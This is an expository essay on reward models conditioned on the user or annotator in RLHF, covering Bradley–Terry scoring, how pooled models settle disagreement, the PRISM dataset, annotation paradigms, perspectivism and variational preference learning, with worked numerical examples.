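# Reward models conditioned on the user or annotator: whose preference they describe and what remains of a correct answer

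## From one score for everyone to a score for each person

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Its developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use it to train or steer a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models give a response the same score no matter who will read it. In the past few years, however, researchers have built reward models that also take information about the person judging as input, so the same answer to the same question can score high for one person and low for another.

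Giving each person their own score adds only one variable to the formula, but it affects what the score means. People in the field describe the score both as a measure of how good a response is and as a prediction of what someone will choose. These descriptions rarely conflict when everyone shares one score, but they do when each person has their own.

### How choices become scores

Most people can compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, so the raw material of a reward model is a comparison. An annotator, meaning a person whose choices are in the training data, reads a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The reward model r gives each response a score, r(x,A) and r(x,B). To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their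 scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, and it is naturally suited to ranking sports teams. Each competitor i has a hidden strength p_i, and i beats j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives the logistic form above. When A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. A wins 73% of the time when its score is 1 higher than B's, and 90% when it is 2.2 higher.

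Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the loss for one comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.69 when the model scores the two responses equally. It falls to 0.11 if the chosen response scores 2.2 higher, and rises to 2.3 if the rejected one does. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many thousands of comparisons.

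The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted choice, and a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as the textbook, that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

The data are also much thinner than in sport. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by votes, where each model had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with one other response, once. The reward model therefore has to learn from similarities between pairs, and any claim like "this annotator picks A 90% of the time" is about the annotator's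 choices across similar pairs.

### What pooling assumes

A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's choices together and gives each response a single score, r(x,y), that does not depend on the annotator. There are two common ways to train one. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice of merging the votes on each pair before training, for instance by majority vote, which leaves the losing votes out of the training data. The other way is to train on every vote as a separate example, so that conflicting votes push the scores in opposite directions.

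Both ways assume that it makes no difference who is choosing. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption preference uniformity and writes it as P(A over B | x, u) = P(A over B | x) for every person u. The paper proves that when the assumption is false, a pooled model that keeps every vote and can take any value predicts exactly the share of votes each response received. If 58 of 100 votes went to A, the model gives A a 58% chance for every person, including those who would never choose A. Li and colleagues allow that uniformity may be reasonable when the aim is to find what people have in common, as with factuality and safety, but they think it fails for style.

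*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In most RLHF data, the annotator's identity is hidden context because developers pool the choices anonymously.

Real networks do not follow the lemma very closely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs where annotators disagreed and found score gaps much like those on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. This does not contradict the lemma, which covers pairs in the training data, because a network scoring new pairs has to extrapolate. But a pooled score may hide disagreement more thoroughly in practice than in theory, and the small pooled gap in the worked example below is probably a best case.

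### Adding the person

A user-conditioned reward model replaces r(x,y) with r(x,y,u), where u carries some information about who is judging. The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss keep the same form, with u as an additional input to both scores. The models differ in what u contains.

The simplest choice of u is an identifier. Dong and colleagues describe a model that takes the annotator's ID as ordinary input at the front of the prompt and learns how to use it. One can also train a separate reward model on each person's choices alone, which needs no u but many choices per person. A more elaborate identifier-based model learns a vector for each ID and is trained on a weighted mix of two predictions, one for that person and one for a generic person. An identifier means nothing for someone who was not in the data, so Li and colleagues give every unknown person the index 0 and a generic vector.

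A written profile is easier to transfer. It may contain demographic facts, preferences people have described themselves, or text that a language model has written from their history. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) generates a persona from a person's earlier choices and uses it to guide the reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on personalized tasks, found that they performed worse when a user's profile was simply inserted than when they had no profile. The profile is a record of past exchanges, and the model has to work out which parts are relevant to the current question. The paper tried adding an intermediate step that turns the history into a list of criteria for that question, which the reward model then applies.

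The remaining option is a user type, a hidden variable that represents how a person's preferences differ from others'. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced variational preference learning, in which a network infers this variable from a few of the person's own choices.

Much of this literature uses "user" for both the annotator, whose choices train the model, and the person the trained system serves, who may not have been an annotator. Dong and colleagues, for example, define u as ranging over annotators and then speak of user preferences. This is harmless when they are the same people, but often they are not. Annotators may be paid workers following written instructions. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists as open questions whether choices that people make at work transfer to end users at all, and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. A model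 conditioned on an annotator's ID has learned how that annotator chose under those conditions. Whether it has learned anything about a different user depends on whether there is a way to relate that user to the annotator, and of the forms of u above, only profiles and types provide one.

### Two readings of the score

On the quality reading, a reward score estimates how good a response is, regardless of who judges it, and annotators are something like instruments for measuring that quality. If one firmly prefers A and another firmly prefers B, they cannot both be right. Collecting many votes helps because their errors average out.

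On the descriptive reading, a reward score describes what some person or group prefers. Two people who choose differently can both be right, and one person's vote is not evidence that the other made a mistake.

Sun and colleagues state the quality reading as a set of assumptions. Every response has a fixed "oracle" utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses has a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. In this model, all disagreement between annotators comes from bias. *SynthesizeMe!* instead assumes a separate unknown reward function for every user, with no oracle utility, so differences between users don't count as bias.

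Many texts treat the reward both as a measure of a response's quality and as a description of people's preferences. Liu and colleagues define it as measuring the quality of the response and, in the next sentence, call it a latent utility. The textbook explains "of high quality" as the chosen answer of a pair. This shorthand is reasonable for a pooled model, which fits either reading. A score gap that corresponds to 58% can be a cautious estimate that A is better, or a report that 58% of choices in this population went to A.

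The right reading of annotators' disagreement may depend on the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that is noise, unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, from disagreement that is signal, which arises because the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) likewise think that combining votes recovers a true signal under certain conditions, such as annotators sharing an understanding of what they are evaluating, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions. This seems right, but someone or something has to decide which kind of question each pair poses, and the votes do not help with that.

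### Ten annotators, one pair

Suppose ten annotators judge a pair of responses, A and B, and similar pairs often enough to reveal each annotator's habits. Six of them pick A 90% of the time, and the other four pick it 10% of the time. Overall, A wins (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/10 = 58% of the comparisons.

| Who is choosing | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, pooled | 58% | +0.32 |
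| Each of the six | 90% | +2.20 |
| Each of the four | 10% | −2.20 |

Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gaps, ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The pooled gap matches none of the ten personal gaps. It also differs from their average, 0.44, because pooling averages the choices before converting them to a score. The pooled score predicts choices hardly better than a coin flip. Its average loss is 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores A and B equally and 0.33 for a model conditioned on who is choosing.

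Training also amplifies a small gap. In the standard set-up, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the best policy multiplies the language model's original odds of giving A rather than the other response by e^(gap/τ), where τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With even odds at the start and τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.32 leads the model to give A about 96% of the time, so the four hardly ever see the response they would have picked.

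Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of how vaccines work, and A is a short answer and B a long one. Poddar and colleagues motivate their method with a similar choice between detailed and concise responses. The conditioned scores look clearly better here. Six people like brevity, four like detail, and +2.20 and −2.20 accurately describe their preferences. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of quality would have to hold that four of the ten are wrong about which explanation is better. That could be true, since long answers can be padded, but few people would insist on it.

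The same votes can occur on a question that has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another correctly answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person chose that answer. If A is Zuma and B is Ramaphosa, six of the ten annotators might choose A because they still think Zuma is president, but B is correct. This is a checkable question, meaning that its answer can be verified in the same way whoever asks it.

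Every number in the table is the same as before, and the data don't contain the fact about South Africa that separates the two cases. The conditioned model again halves the loss, so anyone who selects models by how well they predict choices will again prefer it, though it now rewards a chatbot for telling six people that Zuma is president. Its score of +2.20 still accurately describes those six people's preference but is badly wrong as an estimate of quality. The pooled model's +0.32 also favours Zuma, and majority voting would have removed the four correct annotators before training began. So uniformity, which Li and colleagues thought reasonable for factual matters, gives the wrong answer whenever most annotators are wrong.

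Lambert says in his lecture that people turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", which should avoid this problem. But he also describes developers building preference pairs for mathematics by marking a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one. Both kinds of pair are used with the same loss function, and the resulting model gives the same kind of score for both.

Researchers who let the score depend on the person interpret it in three ways. The first treats it as that person's preference and nothing more, so +2.20 and −2.20 are both correct, about vaccines as well as about Zuma. The second assumes a single quality that some judges perceive better than others, and holds that u should record how far to trust each judge. The third divides the score into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the person. Li and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that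 the shared part of their model can be understood as what users have in common on topics like factuality and safety, though with six of ten annotators choosing Zuma, it is not obvious why the shared part would favour Ramaphosa.

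## The case for scoring each person's preference

People who interpret a reward score as one person's preference usually start with the problems of using one score for everyone. Annotators differ in ways that the training data omit, yet a pooled model must rank all the responses in one order, which can be hard to defend.

### How a pooled model settles disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company that runs it asks customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves high-income students a little time, but low-income students miss information they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

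Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. On average they gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against showing the information, so a pooled model gives it a low score.

This looks like majority rule, but with more than two responses a pooled model does something else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that goes by the average share of comparisons a response wins:

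BC(A) = the average of P(A over B) across all responses B, with A counted as winning half the time against itself

The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score. The table adapts an example from the paper in which three groups of people value three responses differently.

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
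|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each and has by far the highest average value. But B beats C 90% of the time, so it has a higher Borda count than A and the pooled model scores it highest. No set of Bradley–Terry scores could match all three vote shares, because scores that fit A against B and B against C imply that 93% of people choose A over C, when only 60% do.

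Borda count can also reward insincere voting. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive to misreport.

A model conditioned on who is choosing avoids both problems. It can give A to the 60%, B to the 30% and C to the 10%, so everyone gets their favourite. Nobody gains by lying either, as long as each person's choices affect only their own scores. This is probably the best practical argument for conditioning, and it doesn't depend on comparing one person's 10 with another's 3, which comparisons between responses could not support anyway. Suppose half of people prefer B to A and the other half prefer A. Those who prefer B might gain 3 from it while the others lose 1, or they might gain 1 while the others lose 3. The votes split evenly in both cases, but the average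 favours B in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons with hidden context.

Pooling can be harmless. If people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary random error, the pooled scores rank responses by their average value. The argument for conditioning depends on people differing more systematically.

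Hidden context can include more than differences in taste, such as the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the instructions an annotator received. In the main experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the instructions were the hidden context. They trained reward models on comparisons of responses by helpfulness, by harmlessness, or on a mixture of the two with no record of which criterion applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful one to a prompt designed to get around safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on the mixture in 25.1%.

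Their remedy was to have the model output a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by the bottom of that distribution. In one version, this cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the method doesn't give each person a score, and it always treats the harmful response as the wrong one.

Even the Pell Grant example supports the descriptive reading less than it seems to. It is persuasive because the information benefits low-income students, but a student who had never heard of the grant might well have chosen a different response.

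### PRISM

To find out how much preferences differ from person to person, researchers need data that record who chose what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect such data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They object that researchers who attribute feedback to a "generic" human treat the circumstances of particular annotators as universal.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and included samples designed to match the UK and US censuses. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Kirk and colleagues then asked them to have six conversations with models on topics of their choice: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about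 something that people in their community or country would disagree on.

Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier numbers would not influence later ratings. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the participant's pseudonymous ID and detailed profile.

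In the first of three case studies using the data, Kirk and colleagues examine whether different people raise different topics. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, left the rest as outliers, and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each topic. About 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and participants in every other region asked less about abortion than those in the US. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. Of the 14 participants who asked whether God exists, half were religious.

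Because of this overlap, different participants rated the same answer to the same prompt in 40 cases, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. In 44 other cases, one participant received the same answer more than once, usually from two versions of one model, and their highest and lowest ratings were only 6 points apart on average.

This evidence that the rater matters is weaker than it first looks, because many of the 40 cases are greetings. Eight people rated "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their ratings ranged from 21 to 100. It seems unlikely that they held such different values about a greeting. Some people may give higher ratings in general, and Kirk and colleagues concede that their data cannot separate such habits from real differences in how well the models serve people. A constant habit of this kind would not affect a reward model trained on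 comparisons, which uses only which answer a person rated higher. Participants rated the duplicates side by side, so the 6-point gap provides little evidence about whether a preference lasts. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the participants, can examine that.

The second case study ranks the 21 models using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 participants, balanced across the three types of conversation. A model counted as beating another if its rating was more than five points higher. The ranking depended heavily on who rated the models. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants counted, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

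Some of this movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants and found that almost any of the top ten models could rank first. PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, so a model could move several places between the two regional rankings by chance, even if people in both regions had identical tastes.

In the third case study, different groups each choose one model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US and UK samples, along with groups of 100 made up entirely of men, of white people, or of people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model with its highest average rating, and Kirk and colleagues then measured how satisfied the wider population would be with that choice. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US sample, groups of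 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made choices that were better for the population as a whole than those of representative groups, but worse for non-white people.

The most popular model in the US sample was the participant's favourite in only 45% of the opening rounds it appeared in, though this is well above the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers. Kirk and colleagues conclude that one model should not be expected to suit everyone. However, their figure comes from single answers to single prompts, so part of the remaining 55% must reflect a good model giving a poor answer to that prompt.

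PRISM also cannot be used to estimate how much people disagree in ordinary use, because Kirk and colleagues steered two-thirds of the conversations towards values and controversy. It shows that disagreement can be large on topics where one would expect it, and that pooling people's preferences then makes the result depend on who takes part.

### Asking for a view or setting a standard

PRISM's lack of guidelines follows a distinction drawn by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation asks annotators what they think, which produces a survey of beliefs. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one standard, set out in guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A study of what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a filter that enforces a social media company's policy needs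 prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't think either is better in general. They object to collecting data without choosing between them, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of one standard.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, divided at random into three groups of 20. They asked the first group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They asked the second whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

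| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it equals 1 when everyone agrees. Detailed guidelines raised it greatly. The control group was asked about criteria without the guidelines, and its members agreed no more than the people who gave their personal view. Disagreement also fell on much the same posts in both groups. So a developer who asks annotators to choose the "more helpful" response, with little other guidance, has probably collected personal opinions without meaning to.

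The high agreement in the guidelines group shows that 20 people can apply the same rules, not that their labels are correct. A reward model trained on such labels scores a response the same for everyone, but on a contested question the score may measure only how well the response follows the guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in descriptive data. As with the votes on the South African president, the labels alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from different beliefs or from a mistake. They also note that getting a representative picture of beliefs about a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. In PRISM, only 40 pairs of prompt and answer have ratings from more than one person, so a model trained on it has to infer most disagreement from how people rated different answers.

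### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, make a related argument about labelled data in general. They use "perspectivism" to mean building datasets that take account of labellers' different views. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item and then reduce them to one, for instance by a vote that gives reliable raters more weight. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) groups perspectivism with descriptive annotation because both record different beliefs, and contrasts them with the prescriptive approach, which encodes one shared view.

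Basile and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism by what researchers do with labels. Later writers have given the distinction a broader meaning. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies perspectivism to political images, describes the weak form as assuming that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it. It describes the strong form as assuming that there are several valid answers and that correctness is relative to a group.

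A reward model can be trained in a perspectivist way without representing different people's preferences. Some pooled reward models train on every vote separately, which keeps all the labels. Basile and colleagues describe this as the easiest way to practise strong perspectivism, although their own summary of methods classifies it as weak. But the resulting reward model still gives everyone the same score.

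In their examples from medicine, pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides agreed with a kappa of 0.25, and doctors looking for ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, in recordings of brain activity reached 0.29. Both figures are close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found for personal views on hate speech. Few people would infer that there is no fact about whether a patient's brain is short of blood, because the task is hard and doctors make mistakes. Low agreement therefore cannot show that a question has no correct answer. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and ask under what conditions it can be done at all.

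### Three strengths of commitment

Someone who conditions a reward model on the person might be making any of three claims, which writers don't always distinguish. The prediction claim is that knowing who is choosing helps predict the choice. The target claim is that a system should aim to give each person what that person prefers. The third claim, the denial, is that nothing makes one response better than another beyond what people prefer.

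The prediction claim requires no view about quality. Basile and colleagues cite work on medical images in which models learned each rater's labels alongside the majority's and classified the images more accurately as a result. Röttger and colleagues cite work on question answering that modelled annotators separately to reduce their biases. In both cases, researchers conditioned on the person to get closer to a correct answer. A developer could likewise use a conditioned model to find which annotators think Jacob Zuma is still president and discount their votes on that question. The theorems of Siththaranjan and colleagues also need only the prediction claim, since they assume that hidden context affects choices without assuming anything about whether it should.

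A developer who trains a language model to maximise a user-conditioned score commits to the target claim, whatever they believe about quality. Kirk and colleagues adopt the claim in their third case study, where "welfare" means how highly people rate a model or how often they choose it. In their discussion, they caution that people may prefer things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that seem human despite evidence of harm, or things that conflict with other people's interests, and they ask whether "legitimate" feedback has limits. Drawing those limits requires some standard other than preference, so they seem to hold the target claim with exceptions. Their participants were also divided over how important it was for a model to be aligned with their values, and their ratings spread widely on both sides of an average of 54 out of 100.

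Researchers in this literature deny correct answers less often than their language suggests. Röttger and colleagues come closest when they write of hate speech that "there is no single objective truth". But that claim covers only one kind of question, and their advice doesn't depend on it, since a company can need consistent labels and a sociologist can need a survey whether or not such a truth exists. Basile and colleagues call full objectivity "a mirage" because every judgement depends on its circumstances. But they also discuss raters' mistakes and hope for models that predict them, which makes sense only if some answers are wrong. Kirk and colleagues place questions on a spectrum from the capital of France to whether abortion is wrong. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* explicitly keeps ground truth for factual tasks.

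A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good or right whatever anyone prefers, can accept both the prediction claim and the target claim. What is good for someone often depends on facts about them, including their tastes. If a short explanation of vaccines serves one reader better and a long one serves another, a realist can count each of these as a fact about quality and use each reader's choices as evidence. Even when she thinks someone's preference is mistaken, she may hold that a chatbot should respect it, because adults are entitled to make up their own minds. She only has to reject the inference from "this system should serve people's preferences" to "no answer is better than any other".

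A developer can train a reward model without denying that quality exists apart from preference. The denial makes a difference when people choose a false answer. A realist can say that the score of +2.20 for Zuma is a bad target because Zuma is not the president. Someone who accepts the denial even for factual questions can't say that, but can reasonably reply that the six annotators wanted a true answer and failed to pick it. PRISM offers some support, as its participants gave qualities such as factuality and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. On this view, the proper target is what people would choose if they knew the facts. A reward model trained on their actual choices doesn't estimate that, and to correct its score a developer would first have to find out who the president is.

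## A reward model that infers the user's type

A developer who has seen ten annotators make a few dozen choices each can tell the six who like short explanations of vaccines from the four who like long ones, but a new chatbot user has made no choices yet. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues, estimates a user's type from a handful of her choices, without a profile or a predefined list of types. Beyond ordinary preference data, it needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

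### From a few choices to a hidden variable

VPL trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder takes several pairs of responses and one person's choice from each pair. In the version for language, a pretrained language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair, then merges the pairs.

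The encoder produces a distribution q(z | D), where D is the set of pairs the person has judged and z is a hidden variable that represents the user type. This type is a list of numbers rather than a category. The list has 512 numbers in the experiments with the language model GPT-2 and 1,024 in those with Llama 2. For each number, the encoder gives a mean, which is its best estimate, and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.

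The reward model draws a value of z from this distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new prompt and response, and computes a score r(x,y,z). The Bradley–Terry formula then gives P(A over B | x, z) as before.

Training needs many examples that each combine some of a person's past choices with a new choice to predict. Poddar and colleagues therefore repeat each labelled pair four or eight times, each time giving the encoder a different sample of the same person's other choices.

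### What training maximises

Ideally, training would make the observed choices as probable as possible, averaged over every value that z could have. Nobody can compute that average over hundreds of dimensions, so VPL maximises a substitute. For each annotator, it is

E[log P(chosen over rejected | x, z)] − β × KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | D) and over the annotator's comparisons.

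The first term, the choice likelihood, is the Bradley–Terry loss with the sign reversed, so it rises as the model gives higher probability to the choices the person made. The reward model gets information about the person only through z, so this term also trains the encoder to put into z whatever in D helps predict those choices.

The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this person is from the prior p(z) and is zero when the two are the same. The prior is the distribution of z for someone the model knows nothing about, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in the list. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each annotator a precise and arbitrary position, which would fit the training choices but reveal little about new people. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. When β =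 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the average that VPL cannot compute.

### A new user makes five choices

Suppose z has only two values, "short" and "long", in the proportions of the running example. Before the new user has chosen anything, the model gives her a 60% chance of being the "short" type, which picks the short explanation 90% of the time, and a 40% chance of being the "long" type, which picks the long one 90% of the time. She then judges five pairs. Both types choose alike on the second pair, which might be a clear explanation and a garbled one. Bayes' rule gives the following estimates.

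| Her choice | Chance that she is the "long" type | Chance that she picks the next long answer | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 42% | 0 |
| Long over short | 86% | 79% | 0.45 |
| Clear over garbled | 86% | 79% | 0.45 |
| Long over short | 98% | 89% | 0.82 |
| Short over long | 86% | 79% | 0.45 |
| Long over short | 98% | 89% | 0.82 |

Here, one choice by the user provides most of the evidence about her type because the types are so distinct. The model learns nothing about her type from the pair on which all types agree, and one mistaken choice cancels the evidence from one earlier choice.

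The real encoder learns its updating rule from data, so nothing guarantees that it follows Bayes' rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related encoder in which the narrowing is explicit. It gives each judged pair its own mean and variance, then combines them by adding up their precisions (one divided by the variance). Four equally informative choices cut the variance to a quarter of what one choice gives. In the paper's model of PRISM participants, a person with three judged pairs had an uncertainty of 0.75, while another with ten pairs, whose choices were spread across five styles, still had 0.56. Because the formula does not widen the estimate when choices conflict, the encoder has to have learned to give each conflicting choice a large variance.

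Uninformative pairs also mattered in one of Poddar and colleagues' robot simulations, where accuracy rose with the number of questions because a longer list was more likely to include some on which users differed. They therefore had VPL select the questions expected to be most informative about z, which achieved the same performance in their simulations with half as many questions. Estimating z is also fast. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per user for VPL, once the language model had processed the pairs, against 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that need further training for each user.

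### Simulated robots and simulated readers

Poddar and colleagues first tested VPL on simulated control tasks, where they could specify exactly what each simulated user wanted. In a maze, each user wanted the agent to reach a location of a particular colour. In other tasks, users differed on which of two places on a table a robot arm should put a box in, or which of five places in a home a household robot should put a bowl in. In another, they differed on whether the household robot should sort kitchen objects by material or by function. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on simulated choices and then obtained a policy that maximised its scores. The policy worked best when they rescaled the scores to make them comparable across values of z.

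The pooled model did badly wherever users disagreed. In the maze, its policy went to the wrong goal, and it chose the desk for the bowl because most users preferred that spot. VPL's policies succeeded more often on all four tasks and did about as well in the maze as a policy that knew each user's goal. VPL also beat the other methods when 100 simulated users each ranked the five places for the bowl.

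For language, Poddar and colleagues tested only whether the reward model predicted choices, and didn't train a chatbot on its scores. Their first dataset, Pets, has a single prompt asking for a comment on a kind of pet. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs.

They built the second dataset from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each "user" in the new dataset always picks the response with the higher score on one of these attributes. One version has two such users, for helpfulness and honesty, and the other has four. The table shows the share of choices that each model predicted correctly when built on GPT-2. The distributional model, from Siththaranjan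 and colleagues, outputs a range of scores but doesn't condition on the person.

| Dataset | Pooled model | Distributional model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues summarise the gain over earlier methods as 10–25%. The gain over the pooled model is 8 percentage points with four UltraFeedback users and 25 with two. In a single run on Llama 2 with two users, the gain was 29 points, from 47.2% to 76.4%.

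These gains depend heavily on how the users were made. The two-user version includes only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which the users disagreed and neither was undecided. On each of these pairs, a single score for everyone is right about one user and wrong about the other, so the pooled model's 49.8% follows from the test's design. The result shows that VPL can find a difference between users when the data contain only their disagreements.

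The simulated users are also much simpler than people. Each judges responses by a GPT-4 score for a single attribute, while real readers weigh helpfulness against honesty differently from one question to the next. The task was also unusually simple, because VPL inferred z from eight answers drawn from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2. The encoder could therefore learn what each answer indicated about the user. Poddar and colleagues say they had to create synthetic data because realistic data from diverse users did not exist at scale.

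VPL still beat the earlier methods when 25% of the answers used to infer z were reversed. At 50%, where the answers carry no information, it matched the pooled model. Trained on a single user who cared only about honesty, VPL predicted 77.2% of choices correctly and the pooled model 77.0%, so modelling differences between users didn't reduce accuracy when there were none.

Poddar and colleagues list β as 0.0001 for Pets and 0.0 for UltraFeedback in their language experiments. Unless the 0.0 is rounded, they ran the UltraFeedback experiment with no penalty, and nothing kept the encoder from producing overconfident estimates. The high accuracy would still hold, but it would be little evidence of how well the full objective works or how reliable VPL's uncertainty estimates are.

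### When the model ignores the hidden variable

The model can also do well on the objective without using z. If the encoder returns the prior for every user, the penalty is zero and the reward model becomes a pooled one. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with hidden variables.

In the running example, knowing a person's type lowers the average loss on a choice from 0.68 to 0.33, a gain of 0.36 when calculated from the unrounded losses. Identifying everyone's type adds an average penalty of 0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(1/0.4) = 0.67. With one choice to predict for each set of earlier choices, a model that identifies every type has a worse objective at β = 1 than one that ignores z, and a better one only if β is below about 0.53.

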